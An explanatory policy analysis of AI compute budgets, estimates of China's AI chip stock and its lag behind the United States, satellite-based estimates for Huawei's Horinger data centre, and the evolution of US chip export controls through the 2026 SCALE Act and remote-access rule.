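Developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, not on the final training runs of the models they release. Using press reports about documents shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. These figures are approximate, partly because the documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last months of the year.

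OpenAI's research budget has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. For the share that goes to final training runs, the best newer evidence comes from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with OpenAI:

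| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months ending | December 2024 | September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final training runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as these companies on final training runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. The gap in actual computation is probably somewhat smaller, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix errors or wait between runs.

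Experiments suit weaker chips because they are separate jobs and many are small. A developer with 10,000 GB200s could run 100 experiments at once on 100 chips each. With 32,000 Ascend 910Cs, it could run the same 100 experiments on 320 chips each. A developer with a tenth of the total compute can run a tenth as many experiments, or the same number at a tenth of the size. But the biggest trial runs have the same problems as any large pre-training run, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

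A developer that trails the leaders may also need fewer experiments, because it can see which ideas worked for others. Denain and Wu reasoned that such a developer should spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

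### Users and developers

The work of serving users can be split across chips just as easily. OpenAI had around a billion users and, at the end of 2025, used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for inference, or one for every 1,150 users. At the same rate, serving all of China's 1.4 billion people would take about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The estimate is rough because OpenAI also serves businesses, and because agent users need far more compute than people who only chat.

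Total compute also limits how many serious developers a country can support, since each needs compute for its own experiments, training runs and inference. The United States has enough for several. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Smaller developers and uses such as recommending videos and advertisements took up much of the rest.

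China has less total compute than the United States and divides it among more companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If 24 Chinese developers shared 2.8 million H100-equivalents equally, each would have about 117,000, slightly more than the 103,000 OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

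### How much compute China has

The figure of 2.8 million comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which added up the chips China could have obtained by every route:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
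| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Corvino separately estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models, and arrived at nearly the same number. ChinaTalk now puts the total at 2.5 to 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but individual parts of the estimate are still sensitive to new information. News of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

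Without rented compute, the total is about 1.8 million H100 equivalents. Chinese figures are lower but of the same order of magnitude. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an industry conference's figure of 788 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits for June 2025, which equals about 800,000 H100s. A Chinese government speech put the total at 1,590 exaFLOP/s by the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s if that figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic.

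Counting chips instead of compute makes China look much closer to the United States. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from an American think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a threefold gap. Epoch AI puts the US share of world compute at 72% and China's at 10%, a gap of about sevenfold. China has many weak chips, such as the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates the H20's value for serving users, because the chip has slow arithmetic but fast memory.

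### Whether China already has enough

In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Huang argued that China already had enough total compute for the capabilities that worried Patel. He said that the type of compute used to train Anthropic's Mythos Preview was abundant in China, and that China had reached the necessary threshold "and beyond". On this view, selling China more chips would add little to the danger.

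Patel replied that there was no key threshold and that "any marginal compute is helpful" because it lets a developer train a better model and run more copies of it. He accepted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but he thought the important thing was that an American company had done it first. Anthropic held Mythos back for about a month while American companies fixed the weaknesses the model had found in their software.

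Huang's argument is about whether China can reach a capability and Patel's is about when, so both can be right. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability over time, so a country with millions of H100-equivalents will probably reach it eventually. But defenders benefit from a head start even if the attacker is certain to catch up. Huang himself said that the United States should always be first and have more compute.

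Patel's argument also has a weak point. Extra compute for China matters only if it removes lead time that American defenders would have used. A month was clearly useful for repairing software. It is less clear what defenders could do with an 18-month lead that they couldn't do with 12 months.

### Converting a gap into time

If the leader's compute grows by the same factor each year, we can work out how long ago the leader had as much as the follower has now:

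**lag in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)**

Somala and Bye estimate that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much compute a year as Huawei. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although data since early 2025 are limited. At 4.5-fold annual growth, a 25-fold gap is equivalent to a lag of 2.1 years.

That calculation combines one quantity's gap with another's growth rate. It is better to use the growth rate of whatever is being compared. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, the world's total threefold and OpenAI's compute fourfold:

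| What is compared | Gap | Yearly growth | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output of Nvidia and Huawei | 25 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 years |
| Total compute in the United States and China | 7 times | 3 times | 1.8 years |
| OpenAI and a developer with a tenth of China's 2.8 million | 6 times | 4 times | 1.3 years |

OpenAI's history supports the last row. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. It would have passed 280,000 in around September 2024, about 15 months before the end of 2025.

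The lag in yearly output is much longer than the others because it leaves out imported chips, rented chips and everything bought in earlier years. It also doesn't measure how much compute either country would devote to a single model. A developer in China that got a large enough share of the national total could be closer to its American rivals than Huawei is to Nvidia.

The formula also implies that, at threefold growth, 10% more compute would shorten China's lag by about a month, as long as Anthropic held Mythos back. Doubling China's compute would shorten the lag by seven or eight months. McGuire estimates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so these chips would raise China's total from 2.8 million to 5.8 million and cut the lag by about eight months.

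The estimate that a sevenfold gap corresponds to 1.8 years assumes steady growth. Epoch AI expects that leading developers may run out of capacity they can take over from other users within a few years, after which their compute could grow more slowly. If yearly growth fell to twofold, the same gap would correspond to 2.8 years.

### Why Chinese models are closer than the formula predicts

Chinese models seem to be less than a year behind US models. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said the gap could be as long as nine months, but did not present that as typical. Test scores look closer still. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance difference at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US*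 (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October.

We can't convert these percentages into months. A small difference in scores may take a long time to close, and scores on an old test bunch together as every model approaches the maximum. Comparisons of released models also miss models that developers hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The lag may therefore be longer than it looks, but there are also good reasons to expect it to be shorter than the difference in compute suggests.

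Adding rented foreign compute, which ChinaTalk estimates at one million H100-equivalents, to the 1.8 million inside China reduces the predicted national lag from 1.8 years to 1.4. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that the real amount is unknown because cloud providers don't publish it. Across ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, the lag would be 1.5 to 1.1 years.

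Much of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia and includes chips far better than Huawei's. ChinaTalk thought Chinese developers probably couldn't use it for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that this was not a serious barrier, and seems to be right. Chips in a Malaysian data centre exchange gradients with each other, so having the engineers in Beijing doesn't slow the exchange. The reader suggested that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

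Chinese developers may also use their compute more efficiently. With rented chips counted, they would need to get about twice as much out of each unit of compute as American developers do to cut the lag from 1.4 years to nine months. Huang thinks algorithms matter more than hardware, and says good computer science can bring tenfold gains while transistors improve by about 25% a year. Bloomberg Intelligence likewise says Chinese companies take a leaner approach than American ones. But American developers can copy any method that Chinese companies publish, so a twofold advantage would be hard to keep.

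Chinese developers can also copy American ones by training their models on the American models' outputs, a method known as distillation. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, among the pressures on Chinese developers. Even without distillation, knowing that an idea works saves a follower from repeating the experiments that failed. Since experiments make up most of the research budget, this could save far more than a cheaper final training run would.

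For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish capabilities that China develops from its own compute, talent and data from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other means. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A follower that relied heavily on copying would soon have less to copy, so it might not catch up as fast as its present lag suggests. No good measurements exist of how much each explanation contributes, and the explanations overlap, since a developer can, for example, distil a rival's model on rented chips.

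### One total, many owners

CSIS argues that analysts should ask whether China can concentrate enough compute for at least one developer to match the leading American ones, rather than compare national totals.

China's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is large enough for a single training run. A run of 10^27 operations in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, roughly a tenth of that total. This supports CSIS's judgement that China could build clusters for runs on the scale of the largest American ones even while far behind in total compute. CSIS expects this to become much harder by 2030, when it thinks a leading model will need millions of chips.

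Matching a leading developer's entire research programme and services takes far more compute. To have as much as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, a Chinese company would need 62% of China's total, or nearly everything inside the country if it couldn't rent abroad. OpenAI had only about an eighth of American compute. Corvino also argued in ChinaTalk that China would need to concentrate its compute, and thought this would be difficult because Chinese companies compete so hard with each other. Even Meituan, best known for delivering food, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Tech Buzz China.

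CSIS expects the Chinese government to push for larger clusters. It points to the National Unified Computing Power Network, begun in 2022 to pool computing power across the country. Pooling helps with experiments and inference, because a central system can send each job to whichever site has free chips. But a large training run needs thousands of those chips at the same time for months, so their owners would have to give up their own work.

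Ownership is a bigger obstacle than distance to training across several data centres. CSIS says such training would require a breakthrough in asynchronous methods, but Epoch AI's calculation for 23 American sites suggests that ordinary synchronous training can work if the fibre links are fast enough. Someone would still have to pay for the links and control all the sites. Spreading chips among many companies also lets more teams try different ideas, which Gul thinks makes China harder to beat than any single developer would be.

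### What satellite images show at Horinger

The best evidence on concentration comes from individual data centres. Cottier and Bye estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei doesn't publish how many chips it has there.

The estimate starts from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much heat it can remove, and so how much power its computers can draw. Huawei's campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have too little cooling for AI chips. That leaves four buildings in the other two zones, with an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts.

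Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were operating. They found what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and coloured "ghosts" around some of the fans, which show that the blades were moving when the satellite took the picture. Three of the buildings seemed to be running by August 2026, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start by December.

To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in a data-centre directory, assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, which gives 170 megawatts for the three working buildings. Cottier and Bye estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips go into operation four months after their sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. This gives 1.5 kilowatts per chip, close to the power an Ascend 910C draws in a CloudMatrix.

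| Date | Working buildings | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 104,000 |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 5 | 141,000 |

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger had in August. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^27 operations would take about a year at Horinger and less than four weeks at Colossus 2. Horinger holds only about 3% of the compute ChinaTalk attributes to China, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

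The method's main weakness is that the images don't show the chips. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, treats satellite images as one layer of evidence to use alongside other records. A building may have more cooling than it needs, and moving fans don't prove that it is full. The 76% figure covers the whole Horinger development area, not just Huawei's buildings. The mix of chips is inferred from sales estimates and the assumed four-month delay, so the result would change if Huawei had installed newer or older models there.

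These uncertainties explain the wide 90% interval, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the top of that interval, Horinger would have about an eighth of the compute in Colossus 2.

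## How export rules weigh single chips against totals

Any limit on China's total compute would depend on estimates as uncertain as the one for Horinger, which are a poor basis for a law. Limits on each chip's performance are easier to enforce, but they don't stop buyers from getting more chips. US export rules have moved between these two approaches since 2022, and Nvidia has designed several chips to comply with the rules.

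### The 2022 rule and the H800

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China, which BIS would normally refuse, if it met two thresholds at once. Its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format, had to come to at least 4,800. Its links also had to reach 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia's A100, its best chip of 2020, met both thresholds, with an arithmetic score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s.

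The link threshold in effect limited clustering, because China could still buy very fast chips as long as their links were slow. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply. It had the same arithmetic speed as the H100, more than three times the arithmetic threshold, but its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900.

Slow links turned out to be a weak restraint, since DeepSeek managed to train V3 on 2,048 H800s by doing without tensor parallelism.

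### Total Processing Performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed, the measure around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), used two other measures:

**Total Processing Performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

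**performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres**

An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its logic die measures 814 square millimetres, and dividing TPP by that area gives a performance density of 19.4. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is based on the format that gives the highest result.

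The trade publication Export Compliance Daily lists the thresholds for the lower of two tiers, which has somewhat lighter restrictions. With the upper tier, they are:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

BIS added density to stop buyers from matching one banned chip with several smaller ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Suppose a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main threshold of 4,800, and the four together would do as much arithmetic as the original. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so the 2023 rule would restrict it. To escape both tiers, the designer would have to spread each small chip's arithmetic over about 2,500 square millimetres of silicon.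 That is twelve times the small chip's original area and about three times the largest die that manufacturers can make.

The rule still lets buyers combine weaker chips, because it exempts any chip with a TPP below 1,600, whatever its performance density. Ten such chips can match an H100 in arithmetic, but the buyer would have to pay for ten chips, with their memory, servers and network connections, to replace one.

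### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, used a full-size Hopper die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links, both directions (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.3 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.3 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 900 |

The H20's TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density was below 3.2, the level that would have put it in the lower control tier despite its TPP. Neither measure includes memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 about 20% more memory bandwidth than the H100. The rules also no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so the H20 could have full-speed links.

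These specifications make the H20 bad at pre-training but good at decode, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. It can do 74 operations at 8-bit precision for each byte it reads from memory. For a model without experts, and ignoring stored context, it could therefore serve about 37 users at once before arithmetic became the limit, compared with about 300 for an H100. With fewer than about 37 users, the H20 is faster than the H100.

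The H20s that Chinese companies bought equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. The 2023 rule therefore limited China's ability to train models much more than its ability to serve users and agents.

In 2025 the Trump administration required licences for Nvidia's H20 and within months assured the company that it would grant them, as The Hill reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stressed that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, replied that the H20 should instead be compared with China's own chips.

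### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule that capped the total TPP of the chips individual countries could import. China was already subject to the chip limits, so the caps applied to other countries, through which chips or computing services might reach it. Most countries outside a group of close allies could import 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company a year did not count towards the cap, so buyers could have avoided it by dividing their orders among many companies.

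The caps never took effect. After protests from the industry and US allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

### The H200 decision

In January 2026 BIS relaxed the limit on single chips and added a condition on volume. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is eligible for this review. The B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits. The 2023 rule had not limited memory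 bandwidth.

The volume condition limits the total TPP of each product shipped to China to half of what American customers receive, regardless of how much compute China already has, makes, smuggles or rents. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that China could get the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, or 2.3 million if the government approved exports of every eligible chip. In H100-equivalents, even the lower figure is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output for 2026.

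Huawei's strategy of joining many weak chips seems to have influenced the decision. Moolenaar protested to Lutnick in a December 2025 letter (House Select Committee on China, 2025), which quotes a Bloomberg report that White House officials thought CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. He objected that CloudMatrix needed more than five times as many chips to do so, and that the comparison ignored "aggregate compute", which he considered decisive. Moolenaar was right that comparing two systems gives little indication of how many of them each country can build.

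### A 10% cap and the SCALE Act

Moolenaar had already proposed a limit on totals in August 2025, in another letter from the House Select Committee on China. He wanted Nvidia to sell China chips only slightly better than the best China could make in commercial quantities. To prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", he also wanted to hold China's total compute to 10% of America's, counting both the chips China made and those it bought.

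His bill of April 2026, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (SCALE Act), would write both ideas into law. No exported chip could exceed 110% of the performance of the best chip China makes at scale. The bill also sets a lower cap on totals. The Commerce Department would normally refuse a licence if the export would raise the hardware available to China and other adversaries above 5% of America's.

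Epoch AI estimates that China has about 14% as much compute as the United States, which suggests it is already well over both caps. The SCALE Act also counts compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would raise the percentage. Unless the government's own counts were far lower, neither cap would allow any exports.

The 110% limit is also stricter than it looks. To count as made at scale, a chip must come from a factory in China and be produced in enough volume to meet at least a quarter of annual demand from China and the other countries of concern. This would exclude 910Cs with dies made in Taiwan. The most likely candidate is the Ascend 950PR, with about 750,000 chips in 2026. Each is worth about half an H100, so they could meet a quarter of demand only if total demand were at most about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year. If no Chinese chip qualified, the Commerce Department would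 have to refuse all exports of AI chips to China.

If the 950PR did qualify, the limit would be a TPP of about 8,800, which the H200 exceeds but the H20 does not. The bill also requires a measure of memory, and 110% of the 950PR's bandwidth is 1.76 TB/s. If a chip had to meet each limit separately, even the H20 could not be exported, because its bandwidth is too high.

AIP's bill tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors and no action since Moolenaar introduced the bill on 15 April. Congress is much closer to passing a simpler limit on single chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 policy in place. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed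 to attach the act and two other bills to the annual defence bill.

### Limits on remote access

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this route. BIS (2026) described the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

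Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. The limit, equal to about 760 H100s or 200 B300s, applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Those 200 B300s would have only about 500 H100-equivalents of 8-bit compute, because their high TPP comes from the 4-bit format. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

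The rule restricts large training runs much more than work that is easy to divide. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would be far above the limit in any one data centre, and linking several smaller sites would not help because BIS would add them together. A company could still run experiments or serve users from many separate sites, each below the limit. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use a million H100-equivalents abroad, and renting that many without a licence would take more than 1,300 unlinked data centres. The rule would therefore probably restrict this kind of work too, if BIS could enforce it.

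Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are and which sites are linked. Morrison Foerster define linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". They suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Because BIS sees a risk that chips will be diverted to China from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, it also added licence requirements for chips going to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

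### What officials can check

Limits on single chips are much easier to check than limits on totals. TPP and density follow from a chip's design, so a laboratory can test one H200 and know the result for all of them. But Nvidia could design the H800 and H20 to be strong in whatever BIS didn't measure. Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, and using H200s instead of B300s costs about 50% more.

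A limit on totals restricts the quantity of compute directly, and it is closer to what determines how many experiments, users and agents a country can support. If the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China are about a seventh of the American total, the United States has about 13 million, and Moolenaar's 10% cap would be 1.3 million. Such a cap is hard to apply because the chips are hard to count, and ChinaTalk's 90% interval for smuggled chips alone is almost as wide as the whole cap.

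Newer evidence has not settled the matter. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H200s, or 1.9 million if they were all GB200s, based on the power use of the servers described earlier. ChinaTalk's central estimate of smuggled compute is 452,000 H100-equivalents, though some of the chips SemiAnalysis counted may have arrived after ChinaTalk made its estimate.

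Estimates of Chinese production are just as unreliable. Moolenaar's August letter used the Commerce Department's forecast of Huawei's 2025 output, which was a quarter of SemiAnalysis's. The SCALE Act would require the government to publish regular estimates, with a classified annex. The Chip Security Act, which CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes as a response to smuggling, would require AI chips to include location verification. This could help officials count American chips but not Huawei's.

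Even with perfect counts, a cap would directly limit only American exports. If Chinese factories made enough chips to exceed the cap, the United States could stop selling chips to China, but it would need other measures, such as controls on chipmaking equipment, to slow their production.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang and the Trump administration argue that refusing to sell chips helps Huawei. According to Lawfare, the administration sees a choice between earning billions from sales to China and ceding the market to Chinese chipmakers. Chinese analysts quoted in a state newspaper article, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), also thought that demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips, but accepted that tighter controls could restrict access to advanced computing. Moolenaar partly shares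 this concern. One stated aim of the SCALE Act is to crowd out Chinese chipmakers in their home market.

The argument is plausible for software. DeepSeek and MiniMax have put a lot of work into making their models run well on Ascends, and they would have had less reason to do so if they could buy as many Blackwells as they wanted. Their work makes the Ascend more useful to other customers.

The argument that competition from Nvidia holds Huawei back is much weaker for the number of chips Huawei makes in the next year or two. A memory shortage limits Huawei's output, so losing some customers to Nvidia would hardly reduce it, and gaining more would not quickly increase it. US controls on memory and chipmaking equipment also directly limit production.

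Over a longer period, high prices and guaranteed customers could help pay for new factories. But the Chinese government supports domestic chipmakers whatever the United States decides. It delayed approval of H200 imports in early 2026, and according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Moolenaar cited, it had been rationing SMIC's production capacity in Huawei's favour. Selling China 900,000 H200s would therefore give it a large amount of compute immediately, while any resulting reduction in its own factories' capacity would be uncertain and take several years.
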